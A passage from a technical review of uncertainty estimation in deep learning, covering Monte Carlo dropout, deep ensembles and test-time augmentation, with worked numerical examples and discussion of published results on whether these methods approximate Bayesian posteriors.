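where r is the dropout rate and l, the prior length-scale, sets how strongly the prior favours small weights. This has the form of the standard loss with weight decay, a penalty of λ times the sum of squared weights. Anyone who has trained a network with dropout and weight decay has, on this account, already carried out approximate Bayesian inference. Equating λ with the bracket gives the noise precision:

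τ = (1 − r) l² / (2Nλ)

The total predictive variance is 1/τ, for the noise, plus the variance across the T passes.

With a dropout rate of 0.1, a length-scale of 1, 1,000 examples and a weight decay of 0.0001, τ is 4.5 and the noise variance is 0.22. Doubling the dataset while leaving the other settings alone raises the calculated noise variance to 0.44, although the noise in the data has not changed. This happens because the formula calculates the noise level implied by the other settings rather than measuring it from the data. The weight decay should therefore shrink in proportion to 1/N. In their regression tests, Gal and Ghahramani searched for the τ that gave the best predictions on validation data and derived the weight decay from it.

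They also argued that dropout approximates the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, which is a stack of Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. Its uncertainty typically grows with distance from the training data, and the theory suggested that dropout's uncertainty would too.

### The first experiments

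The experiments in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* used small datasets and networks by today's standards. One set of networks was trained on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, then used to extrapolate beyond them. The networks had four or five hidden layers (layers between input and output) of 1,024 units, and dropout rates of 0.1 or 0.2. Far from the data, a network with dropout switched off confidently predicted a senseless value. With dropout on, the average prediction was just as wrong, but the predictions varied widely. Farther from the data, this spread kept growing with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, but levelled off with tanh units, whose output has an upper limit.

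The researchers trained a network on handwritten digits and showed it a "1" at twelve stages of rotation. It classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. Over 100 passes on one image it labelled 5, the probability of that class ranged from nearly 0 to nearly 1, so a user could have sent the image to a person to classify.

They also compared dropout with two other approximate Bayesian methods on ten regression datasets. Dropout had the highest average log-probability for the test outcomes on all ten, and an error at least as low as the others on nine. On Boston house prices, its error was 2.97 and its log-probability was −2.46, compared with 3.01 and −2.57 for the better rival, probabilistic backpropagation. The difference in error was much smaller than the standard errors. The same network without dropout scored 3.07 and −2.59, so dropout helped on this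 dataset. These scores are weak evidence about the spread itself, because the dropout rates were only 0.05 and 0.005 and much of the predictive variance probably came from the tuned noise level.

### A spread that need not shrink

In 2016 Ian Osband objected that dropout's spread reflects the chosen rate and need not shrink as data accumulate, as a posterior should. One weight is enough to show the problem. Suppose the data follow y = 2x without noise and every example has x = 1, so every target is 2. The model multiplies x by a weight w, with a dropout rate of 0.5. Half the time it outputs 0, and half the time it outputs 2w, because the software doubles the surviving value. The average loss is

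½ × (2 − 0)² + ½ × (2 − 2w)²

which is lowest at w = 1. The trained model therefore outputs 0 or 2 with equal probability, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. Ten examples or ten million give the same average loss, so the variance stays at 1, even though a single noise-free example determines the slope.

Weight decay does not make the variance shrink as the dataset grows. Adding a penalty of w² to the loss lowers the weight to 2/3 and the variance to 4/9, but the derivation requires a weaker penalty for larger datasets, which moves the variance back up towards 1. Adding units does reduce the variance. If the model receives ten copies of x, each with its own weight and mask, the variance falls to 0.33, and with 100 copies it falls to 0.04. These values depend on the network's width but still not on the number of examples.

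Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the problem extends to any network design. If the dropout rate and regularisation are fixed, duplicating every training example does not change the average loss, so the distribution of dropout predictions stays the same. They called the result somewhat contrived, since real data rarely consist of exact copies, but it shows that the dropout rate does not depend on the amount of evidence.

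Gal and Ghahramani's test on a simulated game showed a related problem. Their program chose each action using a single random dropout pass, so that its uncertainty would make it explore. It reached an average reward of 1 within 25 batches of training, while a standard strategy that mixes in random moves took 175. But it stopped improving after about 1,000 batches, because it was still sampling its moves at random when it should have been using what it had learned.

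### Learning the dropout rate

Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) accepted in *Concrete Dropout* that a fixed dropout rate is a defect, because a network can then reduce the spread of its predictions only by shrinking its weights, which it also needs to fit the data. They instead learned a separate rate for each layer during training.

The training loss for the dropout rate comes from the same variational argument. When the rate can vary, the divergence from the prior includes the entropy of each unit's on-or-off choice, a term that earlier work could omit. This term favours a rate of 0.5, where the entropy is highest. Its influence grows with the number of units and shrinks with the number of examples, so the rate should fall towards zero as data accumulate.

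Gradient-based training cannot adjust the rate directly, because a mask of zeros and ones does not change smoothly with it. Gal and colleagues replaced each zero or one with a number between 0 and 1:

amount switched off = sigmoid([ln r − ln(1 − r) + ln u − ln(1 − u)] / t)

where u is a random number between 0 and 1 and the sigmoid function maps any number into that range. When the temperature t is low, for example 0.1, most results are close to 0 or 1, but they still vary smoothly with r. The name refers to the Concrete distribution, from which these numbers come.

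They tested the method on data from y = 2x + 8 with a noise standard deviation of 1, using three hidden layers of 1,024 units. With 10 examples, the learned dropout rates were near 0.5 in every layer. With 10,000, they were between 0.2 and 0.4, the spread had narrowed, and the estimated noise had approached its true value. On a task that involved labelling every pixel in road scenes, the learned rates gave an average overlap with the correct regions of 67.4 per cent, compared with 67.2 per cent for a hand-tuned rate of 0.2. Learning the rates also improved calibration and avoided weeks of trial runs.

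Concrete dropout therefore allows the spread to shrink, but does not guarantee that it shrinks at the right speed. In the one-weight example, assume a noise variance of 1 and ignore the penalty on the weight. With five examples, the best dropout rate is about 0.00005 and the variance of the predictions is about 0.0002. An exact Bayesian analysis with a vague prior gives a variance of 1/5, a thousand times as much. Wide networks behave differently because the entropy term counts every unit, and their dropout rates may stay high for a long time. Osband and colleagues also noted that the method has no guarantee on its rate of convergence or its error relative to exact inference. Its uneven results in the simulations by Sluijterman and colleagues are consistent with this.

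In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, Chavare (2026) trained a transformer on 85 simulated impacts of a steel bumper beam and tested it on five more. Bands of two standard deviations, computed from 50 passes, contained the true displacement at every time step in all five tests. Ideally they would contain it about 95 per cent of the time, so the bands were somewhat too wide if anything, though five tests are few. The 25 learned dropout rates all started at 0.10 and ended between 0.078 and 0.143. Chavare describes the method as free of hand-tuned settings, but the entropy term had a fixed weight of 0.001. If an engineer kept that weight for a larger dataset instead of dividing by N, duplicating the data would again have no effect.

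### Whether the method is Bayesian

*Variational Bayesian dropout* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018) identified a gap in the original derivation of Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout puts all its probability on a finite set of weight settings, but a posterior with a smooth density gives any finite set a probability of zero. The KL divergence that the derivation is meant to minimise is therefore undefined.

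Gal and Ghahramani had suggested replacing each point with a very narrow normal distribution, and Gal had also suggested rounding the weights to a grid. Hron and colleagues proved that both fixes lead to the same objective in the limit, after subtracting a constant that grows without bound. They named this objective the quasi-KL divergence. Its gradients match those of the original loss, so training does not change. But unlike the objective in ordinary variational inference, it does not bound the probability of the data under the model, a property that helps in choosing priors. This may explain why practitioners have to tune the prior by trial and error. Hron and colleagues left open whether minimising the new objective gives a sensible approximation to the posterior.

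Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that the method is "essentially non-Bayesian". They fitted a model with ten weights to noisy data from a function that the model could represent exactly. Dropout can switch ten weights on or off in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so it gave all its probability to 1,024 functions. The true function was not among them and so had zero probability. Normal approximations to the posterior gave it a positive density.

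That test is harsh on its own, since any finite collection of networks would fail it, including a deep ensemble. A more serious criticism is that the 1,024 functions come from keeping each of the ten trained weights or replacing it with zero. Once training has chosen the weights, the data have no further influence on how these settings spread out, even if the true posterior has a single peak of a quite different shape. Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest instead that dropout changes the model by attaching an on-off switch to each weight. Training then finds a single best value for the weights, while the switches keep their prior probabilities regardless of the data.

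### Low uncertainty between clusters of data

A method with a doubtful derivation could still produce useful predictions, so Foong, Burt and colleagues (2020), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared the predictions with those of the exact posterior. They proved that for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, and no dropout on the inputs, the variance across dropout passes is a convex function of the input, so on a line between two inputs it never exceeds the larger of the values at the two ends. If the variance is 0.1 at each of two clusters of training data, it is at most 0.1 everywhere between them, however wide the gap.

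The proof is short. Without dropout on the inputs, the hidden units' values before masking are fixed for a given input. The output is a weighted sum of these values with independent masks, so its variance is

sum over units of (variance of the masked output weight) × (unit's value)²

A ReLU unit's value is zero on one side of a boundary and rises linearly on the other. Its square is convex, and so is a sum of such squares with positive coefficients. No prior, penalty or better training procedure can change this convexity. The formula may also explain why the carbon dioxide networks had a wide spread far from their data. ReLU values tend to grow with distance, and the spread grows with them, whether or not training data are nearby.

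The exact posterior does not have this limitation. Foong and colleagues approximated it by slow, careful sampling and by a Gaussian process that describes an infinitely wide network. On data in two clusters, both approximations gave much more uncertainty in the gap than at the clusters, while dropout's uncertainty was no higher in the gap.

With two or more hidden layers, dropout can in principle represent any continuous pattern of means and variances, but training did not produce the right one. In networks with up to ten hidden layers, the standard deviation in the region between the clusters was often about ten times too small. When the researchers started training from weights that had the correct pattern, further training removed it, so the training objective is at least part of the cause.

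To see whether this matters in practice, they used 14-dimensional data about ship engines. They started each model with five labelled examples, then repeatedly added the label of the example with the highest predictive variance. The table gives the test error after 50 additions, alongside the error when the examples were chosen at random.

| Hidden layers | Dropout, highest variance | Dropout, random | Gaussian process, highest variance | Gaussian process, random |
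|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

Choosing examples by variance cut the Gaussian process's error by about two thirds. With dropout, it tripled the error of the shallowest network and gave a clear benefit only with three layers. Dropout's variance did not fall in clusters that had already been sampled heavily, as one would expect from Osband's objection, so more examples kept being chosen from them.

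More recent tests gave similar results. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, fitted networks with two hidden layers and a dropout rate of 0.15 to a one-dimensional curve, leaving a gap in the middle of the data. With 15, 50 or 150 training points, the spread of the dropout predictions was almost constant across the range, while predictions from a Gaussian process and a Bayesian network became less certain in the gap. In two dimensions, the dropout predictions had large errors in the unsampled region, but their spread did not increase there, even with 10,000 training points.

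When Djupskås and colleagues combined dropout networks trained from different seeds, the uncertainty did rise in the gap. Combining seeds without dropout matched the Bayesian methods' pattern even better. In these problems, the useful signal came from the variance between seeds, which a single dropout network does not sample. Djupskås and colleagues studied only simple regression and call for further experiments before anyone rejects Monte Carlo dropout.

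### Rate, placement and networks trained without dropout

Researchers often choose the dropout rate that gives the best accuracy, but that rate does not necessarily give a suitable spread of predictions. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) describes a search over dropout rates and weight decay for a network that classifies the spectra of astronomical objects. Accuracy peaked at dropout rates between 8 and 18 per cent, and the final network used the most accurate setting, 12.5 per cent.

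Running more passes cannot correct an unsuitable dropout rate, because it only measures the same distribution more precisely. In *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), changing the number of passes from 200 to 50 or 500 made no significant difference. *Multi-level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) presents a way to estimate the mean and variance across passes with less computation, but notes that these estimates can still be miscalibrated because of the dropout rate or the network design.

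Miscalibration can also affect which score works best. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) tests dropout at a rate of 0.3, with 30 passes, on photographs of diabetic eye disease. The task is to hold back the cases that the model is most likely to get wrong. Ranking the cases by total entropy gives a score of 0.249, compared with 0.425 for mutual information (lower is better). The paper argues that dropout approximates the posterior too coarsely for a purely epistemic score, and that total entropy also includes useful information about noise.

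The derivation assumes dropout before every layer of weights, but image networks have often used it only near the end, as in the rotated-digit experiment. The spread then reflects only the layers from that point on. Dropout on the inputs causes a different problem, because some masks remove every input and the network then gives the same output whatever the original input was. Foong and colleagues showed that such a network, at any depth, cannot have a small spread at both of two inputs if its average predictions for them differ greatly. Learning the dropout rates tends to avoid this problem. In the regression tests by Gal and colleagues, the rate for the input layer always fell to almost zero. On road scenes, the second and last layers learned the highest rates, while an earlier manual search on a similar task had favoured the middle layers.

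Many modern networks are trained without dropout, and the derivation does not justify switching it on afterwards, because training never fitted the weights to work with masks. In the one-weight example, ordinary training gives the correct weight of 2 and a perfect prediction. Adding dropout at a rate of 0.5 makes the outputs 0 or 4, with a variance of 4, while a rate of 0.1 gives a variance of 0.44. The user can obtain almost any spread by choosing the rate, and none of these values depends on how much data the model saw. It is safer to add dropout layers and train again. The astronomical classifier was trained this way, with dropout after each normalisation step, and Chavare trained the crash model from scratch for the same reason. The need for another full training run removes much of the method's appeal for a large network that already exists.

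## Deep ensembles: training the same network from different random starts

A deep ensemble consists of several networks of the same design, each trained separately on the full dataset with its own random seed. The spread of their predictions therefore estimates the seed variance but leaves out the data variance. Researchers had long used ensembles of networks to improve accuracy. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell turned them into a general method for estimating uncertainty in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*.

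### The recipe

Each network outputs a whole distribution, and its training minimises a proper score, which the standard classification loss already is. In regression, the usual squared error judges only the predicted mean, so the recipe gives the network a second output for the noise variance and uses

loss = ½ ln σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

where y is the observed outcome and μ and σ² are the network's mean and variance. A larger variance reduces the penalty for an error but increases the first term. If the squared error at some kind of input averages 9, the loss there is lowest when the variance is also 9.

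The researcher then trains M networks independently, each with its own initial weights and random ordering of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommended training five. They described an optional step, adversarial training, which changes each training input slightly in the direction that increases the loss and trains on both versions. This step improved predictions for handwritten digits at every ensemble size. It made little difference on the regression datasets, and for photographs of house numbers it helped less as the ensemble grew.

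Each member of a deep ensemble trains on all the examples instead of a bootstrap sample, because an ensemble works best when its members are individually accurate and make different errors. In the original experiments, bagging made the results worse.

To combine the members, one averages their class probabilities or, in regression, applies the law of total variance. Suppose five members predict 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 0.8, and the variances they report for the noise average 0.05. The mean of the predictions is 1.0. Their squared distances from it are 0, 0.04, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.04, which average 0.02, so the total variance is

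0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07

The formula that gave 0.02 underestimates the seed variance by a fifth on average, because it measures distances from the mean of the same five members. Dividing the sum of squares by four instead of five corrects this and gives 0.025. Both figures estimate how much a single network varies. The average of five networks has a seed variance of only about 0.025/5 = 0.005, so the recipe's total is the variance for a user who picks one member at random, not for one who averages all five.

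### The first results

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested ensembles of five small networks on ten regression datasets. The table gives the average loss on the test outcomes for six of them, where lower is better. The "disagreement only" column comes from five networks with no variance output, so the spread of their predictions is the whole predictive variance. The dropout figures are Gal and Ghahramani's published results.

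| Dataset | Disagreement only | One network with learned variance | Deep ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 17.28 | 2.55 | 2.41 | 2.46 |
| Concrete | 16.07 | 3.22 | 3.06 | 3.04 |
| Energy | 9.54 | 1.61 | 1.38 | 1.99 |
| Kin8nm | 2.12 | −1.11 | −1.20 | −0.95 |
| Naval | −5.68 | −5.65 | −5.63 | −3.80 |
| Power | 35.78 | 2.82 | 2.79 | 2.80 |

Disagreement among the networks, used alone, did very badly on every dataset except Naval. On one of the others, 80 per cent intervals built from it contained only 20 per cent of the outcomes. Test outcomes include noise, which disagreement does not measure, so this failure is weak evidence about how well disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty. Learning the noise variance produced most of the improvement, and ensembling usually added a smaller gain.

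The deep ensembles had a lower loss than dropout on eight of the ten datasets, often by a small margin, but they also had a larger prediction error on eight. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attribute the larger errors to the training loss, which rewards a good distribution rather than the smallest squared error.

The gains were clearer on ImageNet, a collection of about a million labelled photographs. One network misclassified 22.2 per cent of the test images, five together 19.1 per cent and ten together 18.7 per cent. The loss fell from 0.959 with one network to 0.809 with five and 0.789 with ten. Going from one network to five therefore gave almost 90 per cent of the improvement, and many practitioners still use five.

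The researchers also tested letters on an ensemble trained only on handwritten digits. The members disagreed more about letters that looked unlike any digit, but they agreed most about the letter I, which resembles a 1. They had all been trained on the same digits, so changing the random seed did not make any of them less certain that an I was a 1.

### Why different seeds give different functions

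Researchers often picture training as a descent through a landscape where each point is a setting of the weights and its height is the loss. A deep network's landscape has many low places. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) asked whether the networks at these low places compute different functions or the same function with different weights.

"Deep Ensembles: A Loss Landscape Perspective" (Fort et al., 2019) compares the class labels predicted by image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 from several random starts. Copies saved at different stages of one run had similar weights and mostly agreed. Networks from separate runs had almost unrelated weights and disagreed much more often, although they were about equally accurate.

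The team then imitated Bayesian methods that explore around a single solution. They moved the weights in random directions, applied dropout, or drew weights from normal distributions fitted to the last steps of training. The resulting networks made predictions close to those of the run they came from, even when their weights were far from that run's weights. To measure disagreement on unfamiliar inputs, the team showed photographs of house numbers to the CIFAR-10 classifiers and computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is proportional to the mutual information, across five members of each kind.

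| Source of the members | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Independent runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one run | 0.155 |
| Different stages of one run | 0.153 |
| Normal distribution with correlated weights | 0.087 |
| Normal distribution with independent weights | 0.034 |

Independent runs disagreed about 2.5 times as much as the most varied samples around one run, and 11 times as much as the least varied. At the same accuracy, the gap in diversity was larger for harder problems and more powerful networks.

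Gillis and Trappenberg describe the solutions as lying in separate basins with high-loss barriers between them. This is true along the straight line between two solutions, but Fort and colleagues also connected them by a curved path along which the loss stayed low. The predictions changed substantially along that path, so networks in one connected region of low loss can still compute very different functions.

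Fort and colleagues also varied the initial weights and the data order separately. Both changed the predictions, but the initial weights had a larger effect. The effect of data order increased at higher learning rates, where each training step moves the weights further. Two runs with the same initial weights and data order gave identical predictions on Google's specialised chips, but not on graphics processors.

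These measurements explain why a deep ensemble's predictions usually vary more than those of samples around one solution. They cannot show whether the spread is the right size, because Fort and colleagues compared the methods only with one another, not with an exact posterior or networks trained on fresh data.

### Whether the spread is Bayesian

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called their method non-Bayesian. They argued that Bayesian averaging assumes one setting of the weights is correct and spreads probability over several only because the data cannot yet identify it, whereas an ensemble combines models to obtain a more powerful one. Wilson and Izmailov (2020) replied in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* that deep ensembles behave like the Bayesian average in this respect. All the members have the same design and are fitted to the same data, so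 they should settle on one function as the data accumulate, and their spread should disappear.

Wilson and Izmailov's main argument is that a small number of samples should come from different regions of similar functions. A Bayesian prediction averages the predictions of all possible weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability. A second network from the same region as the first hardly changes this average, while one from elsewhere may change it a lot. On a small regression problem, Wilson and Izmailov approximated the exact Bayesian prediction with 200 runs of a slow sampling method. An ensemble of 50 networks showed similar uncertainty in the gaps between clusters of data, whereas a variational approximation around one solution greatly underestimated it.

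Evidence from climate forecasting is consistent with their claim about accumulating data. For *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), McAfee and Barnes trained three ensembles of 100 networks to forecast El Niño from simulated climate records. The records all began in 1850 and ended in 1949, 2024 or 2098. On separate simulations of the years up to 1949, networks within the ensembles trained on longer records disagreed less. Osband's objection to dropout with a fixed rate therefore does not apply directly to deep ensembles. Still, an ensemble's spread can shrink with more data without ever matching the posterior.

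He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020) explained in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* why the trained networks in a deep ensemble are not draws from a Bayesian posterior, even in the much simplified case of infinitely wide networks trained with squared error. Before training, the random function such a network computes is a draw from a Gaussian process. Training corrects the function at the training inputs and extends the correction to other inputs by a fixed rule, which depends on the neural tangent kernel. The trained functions are draws from a posterior only if this rule fits the correlations between the initial values. In a standard network it does not, because the kernel includes a contribution from the earlier layers that is missing from the initial variance.

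Suppose the initial functions have a variance of 1 at a training input and at a test input, with a correlation of 0.5. A Bayesian who learned the exact value at the training input would move the test value by 0.5 for each unit of correction, which leaves a variance of 0.75. If training moves it by 0.7 instead, the variance across members is

1 − 2 × 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.7² = 0.79

which is not the posterior variance for that prior. He and colleagues supply the missing variance by adding a random function to each member that training never changes. In this example it would also have a variance of 1 at both inputs, with a correlation of 0.9. The combined functions then start with a variance of 2 and a covariance of 1.4, so the correct movement is 1.4/2 = 0.7, exactly what training does. The posterior variance is 2 − 0.7 × 1.4 = 1.02. The extra function adds very little computation, and He and colleagues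 proved that it makes predictions more cautious in the infinite-width limit. With noisy data the members also need noise in their targets and a penalty on their weights, much like the random priors discussed with the bootstrap.

The two positions rest partly on different standards. Wilson and Izmailov want a good approximation to the average prediction from a few networks, while He and colleagues want the correct distribution as the number of networks grows. Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023) formally connected deep ensembles and Bayesian methods in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*. They replaced the search for the best weights, which has many local minima, with a convex search for the best probability distribution over weights. Deep ensembles and variational inference then both fit into one theory of how such a distribution changes during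 training.

Despite that link, an ordinary ensemble is not a sample from the posterior. McAfee and Barnes explain in their summary of the debate that each member stays at a local optimum, so even an infinitely large ensemble would not converge to the posterior. Wild and colleagues designed ensembles whose members interact during training and proved that these converge to a well-defined optimum. But according to McAfee and Barnes, such methods have not beaten ordinary ensembles in practice.

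*Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) states the assumptions under which an ensemble is an approximate Bayesian method, and shows how to obtain this approximation by processing the outputs of a conventional ensemble. The title of *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) describes the method as empirical Bayes, in which the data also determine the prior.

### Ensembles of Bayesian networks

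A posterior has some width around each solution, but a deep ensemble represents each solution by a single point. Including that width should therefore improve the ensemble, and Fort and colleagues, as well as Wilson and Izmailov, reported that it did. But Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, found that the benefit often disappears in larger ensembles.

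They trained 30 networks for each of five combinations of dataset and network design, covering photographs, text and molecules. They then fitted three kinds of approximate posterior around every network and formed ensembles of 2, 5, 10 and 20 networks. One kind, SWAG, fits a normal distribution to the weights that the network passes through during extra training. They ranked five methods from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) by the log-probability each gave to test outcomes from the same source as the training data.

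| Networks in the ensemble | Average rank, plain networks | Average rank, SWAG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 3.1 |

With 10 or more members, the plain ensembles were generally better, though some Bayesian versions did marginally better on the molecules. The Bayesian versions were still slightly better at recognising out-of-distribution inputs, but their predictions on familiar inputs were worse.

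Performance had stopped improving by 200 samples, so a shortage of samples did not explain the result. Equal weighting of the members did not explain it either, since weights fitted to validation data came out almost equal. In all but one of the cases tested on photographs, shrinking the local distributions improved the predictions. The individual networks' predictions may have had too little confidence to combine well, because each network's local width was tuned for use alone and averaging lowered the confidence further. The approximations were also crude, and two of the three covered only the last layer. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against these particular methods than against the idea that a correct posterior would predict better.

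### When the members hardly disagree

The reputation of deep ensembles rests mostly on image classification, and disagreement between members is less useful in some other settings. Graph neural networks make predictions about linked items, such as roads that meet or atoms joined by bonds. In each layer, every item combines its own values with those of its neighbours. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, tested ensembles of five networks on eight datasets and found that the members mostly made very similar predictions.

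On standard image benchmarks, an ensemble gives the correct outcomes about 20 per cent more probability than a single network. For the graph networks, the gain was below 1 per cent in classification and typically about 5 per cent in regression, with a maximum of about 14 per cent. In regression, removing the disagreement term from the ensemble's variance while keeping its averaged prediction gave nearly the same results on two of the three datasets examined. Almost all the improvement on those two therefore came from slightly more accurate predictions.

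The members had reached different weights. A single network built by averaging their weights generally performed worse than one member, which suggests that different weights were producing nearly the same function. That function was often wrong. On a dataset of traffic speeds, the ensemble's loss was 2.39, hardly better than the 2.51 of a single network. Predicting the same distribution for every road gave 1.37, and a Gaussian process designed for graphs gave 0.98. The ensemble's average predictions were reasonably accurate, but its uncertainty was low almost everywhere, including far from the roads with known speeds.

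Vieira and colleagues trace the agreement to the way these networks smooth their predictions. They measure roughness by an energy, the sum over all links of the squared difference between the predictions at the two ends. If every member fits the training labels exactly,

total variance ≤ (average energy of the members − least energy that fits the labels) / λ

where the total runs over the unlabelled items, and λ is small when some of them are poorly connected to labelled ones. Take three items in a row, with known values of 0 and 2 at the ends. If the middle prediction is f, the energy is f² + (2 − f)², which has a minimum of 2 at f = 1. If the members' energy averages 2.5, they have 0.5 to spare. Here λ is 2, so the variance of the middle prediction is at most 0.25. With nine unlabelled items between the ends, λ falls to about 0.098, and the same spare energy allows a total variance of 5.1,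 or about 0.57 per item.

The bound fits one of the measurements well: the largest gain in regression came on a dataset where linked items tend to differ, so the predictions must be rougher. But the bound does not describe training, and smoothing cannot be the whole explanation, because a Bayesian graph network subject to the same smoothing reached a loss of 1.32 on the traffic data.

Disagreement can also collapse in ordinary networks if they are large enough. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, and Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, reported this mainly for heavily overparameterised models and very large ensembles. Kirsch attributes it to a large network behaving like an average of many smaller ones. If each member were the average of 100 independent networks with a seed variance of 4, the variance between members would be only 0.04. The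 bias and data variance would not change, so the model would appear much more certain to a user who relied on disagreement, even though its errors would be much the same. Copies of one pretrained model also tend to make similar predictions because they share most of their training.

### The cost of forcing members apart

An obvious remedy is to reward the members for disagreeing during training. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tried four ways of doing this on 574 ensembles of image classifiers. They started from an exact relation:

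ensemble loss = average loss of the members − diversity

where diversity is zero if the members all make the same prediction. More diversity helps only if it grows faster than the members' own losses.

When the members' predictions are confident and correct, making them more diverse raises the ensemble's loss. Suppose two members each give the correct class a probability of 0.99, so the loss is 0.010. If one of them moves to 0.80 to increase diversity, the members' average loss rises to 0.117 while the diversity is only 0.006, so the ensemble's loss rises to 0.111. At an input where both members give 0.5, moving them to 0.3 and 0.7 leaves the average prediction, and therefore the ensemble's loss, unchanged. Large classifiers are confident and correct on most inputs, and training cannot restrict the extra disagreement to the mistakes because that would require knowing in advance where they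 are. Abe and colleagues found that most of the predictions with extra diversity would have been correct without it.

Encouraging diversity improved 73 per cent of the small-network ensembles. It harmed 61 per cent of the large-network ones and made no significant difference to another 29 per cent. On ImageNet, ensembles of three networks were 71.5 per cent accurate with ordinary training, 71.1 per cent with moderate encouragement of diversity and 70.2 per cent with strong encouragement. Discouraging diversity left 74 per cent of the large-network ensembles as good as before or better. Large regression ensembles could still benefit from encouraging diversity, as the explanation predicts, because one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate.

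Mixing network designs makes an ensemble more diverse without making its individual members worse. In more than 1,000 further ensembles, these mixtures slightly outperformed single-design ensembles whose members were about as good. Choosing better networks helped much more, even though those networks disagreed less with each other.

All these comparisons measure the quality of the averaged prediction, including its calibration. They do not test whether disagreement between members identifies what the model has not learned, and an ensemble could get better at that while predicting slightly worse. In *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) object that disagreement between seeds mainly reflects the randomness of optimisation, and they want members that also differ in their assumptions about future data.

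In each training step, a member learns only from the examples with the highest loss, and the share of examples it uses differs from member to member. With five members and the default setting, the shares are 50, 62.5, 75, 87.5 and 100 per cent. The examples with the highest loss may come from groups that are rare in the training data but could be common later. Wang and colleagues' ensembles worked better than ordinary ones for detecting out-of-distribution inputs and for deciding which medical cases to withhold from automatic classification. However, the spread of the members' predictions no longer estimates the seed variance, because it also depends on the lowest share, which the researcher chooses to represent how different the future data might be.

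## Test-time augmentation: varying the input instead of the model

Test-time augmentation keeps one trained network and changes its input. The user makes several copies of an image and alters each in a way that should not change the correct answer, such as a flip, a crop, a small rotation or a little added noise. The network predicts an answer for each copy, and the user takes the average as the final prediction and the spread as a measure of uncertainty. If a network gives a photograph a 0.9 probability of showing a cat but gives its mirror image only 0.5, the difference must come from the network, because both images show the same animal.

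With a trained network f and K transformations τ₁ to τ_K, the average prediction is

average = (1/K) × sum over k of f(τ_k(x))

and the spread is usually the variance of the K predictions around it, or an entropy. In segmentation the network labels every pixel, so its outputs for the altered copies do not line up. The user therefore reverses each transformation on the output before averaging, which replaces f(τ_k(x)) with τ_k⁻¹(f(τ_k(x))). Flips and quarter turns can be reversed exactly. A rotation by 10 degrees moves pixels to positions between the grid points, and the interpolation this requires can itself change the predictions.

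### Sensitivity to the chosen transformations

The spread measures how strongly the trained network reacts to these particular changes. Kimura and Bondell (2024), in *Test-Time Augmentation Meets Variational Bayes*, approximate it from the network's slope. For a single numerical input and small random changes, and leaving out noise in the outcome, their approach gives

variance of the predictions ≈ (slope of the network at x)² × variance of the change

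If a temperature forecast rises by 2 degrees per unit of a pressure reading, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the reading gives the forecast a variance of about 2² × 0.5² = 1. The amount of training data affects this variance only by changing the slope the network learns. If temperature does depend that steeply on pressure, a perfect network's forecasts would vary just as much, because the added noise would change the correct answer too.

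A network whose output does not change under the transformations has zero spread, however little it has learned. For example, a classifier might give probabilities of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 for the four quarter turns of an image, with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.05. If the averaging is made part of the network, the new network gives 0.5 for all four turns, because each turn leads to the same four copies. Its spread is now zero, although it has learned nothing new about the image. Training on flipped and rotated images has a similar but weaker effect, because it rewards the network for giving the same answer to every version.

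A transformation from outside the training range causes the opposite problem. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, trained a network on images that were flipped or rotated by up to 15 degrees, then tested it with six versions of each image, including rotations of 90 and 270 degrees. If a network gave 0.9 for the four familiar versions and 0.5 for the two unfamiliar ones, the variance would be 0.036. If this happened at every input, the variance would reveal a weakness with those rotations but would not show which inputs were difficult. Some transformations also change the correct answer, as when a 180-degree rotation makes a handwritten 6 into a 9.

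### What averaging removes

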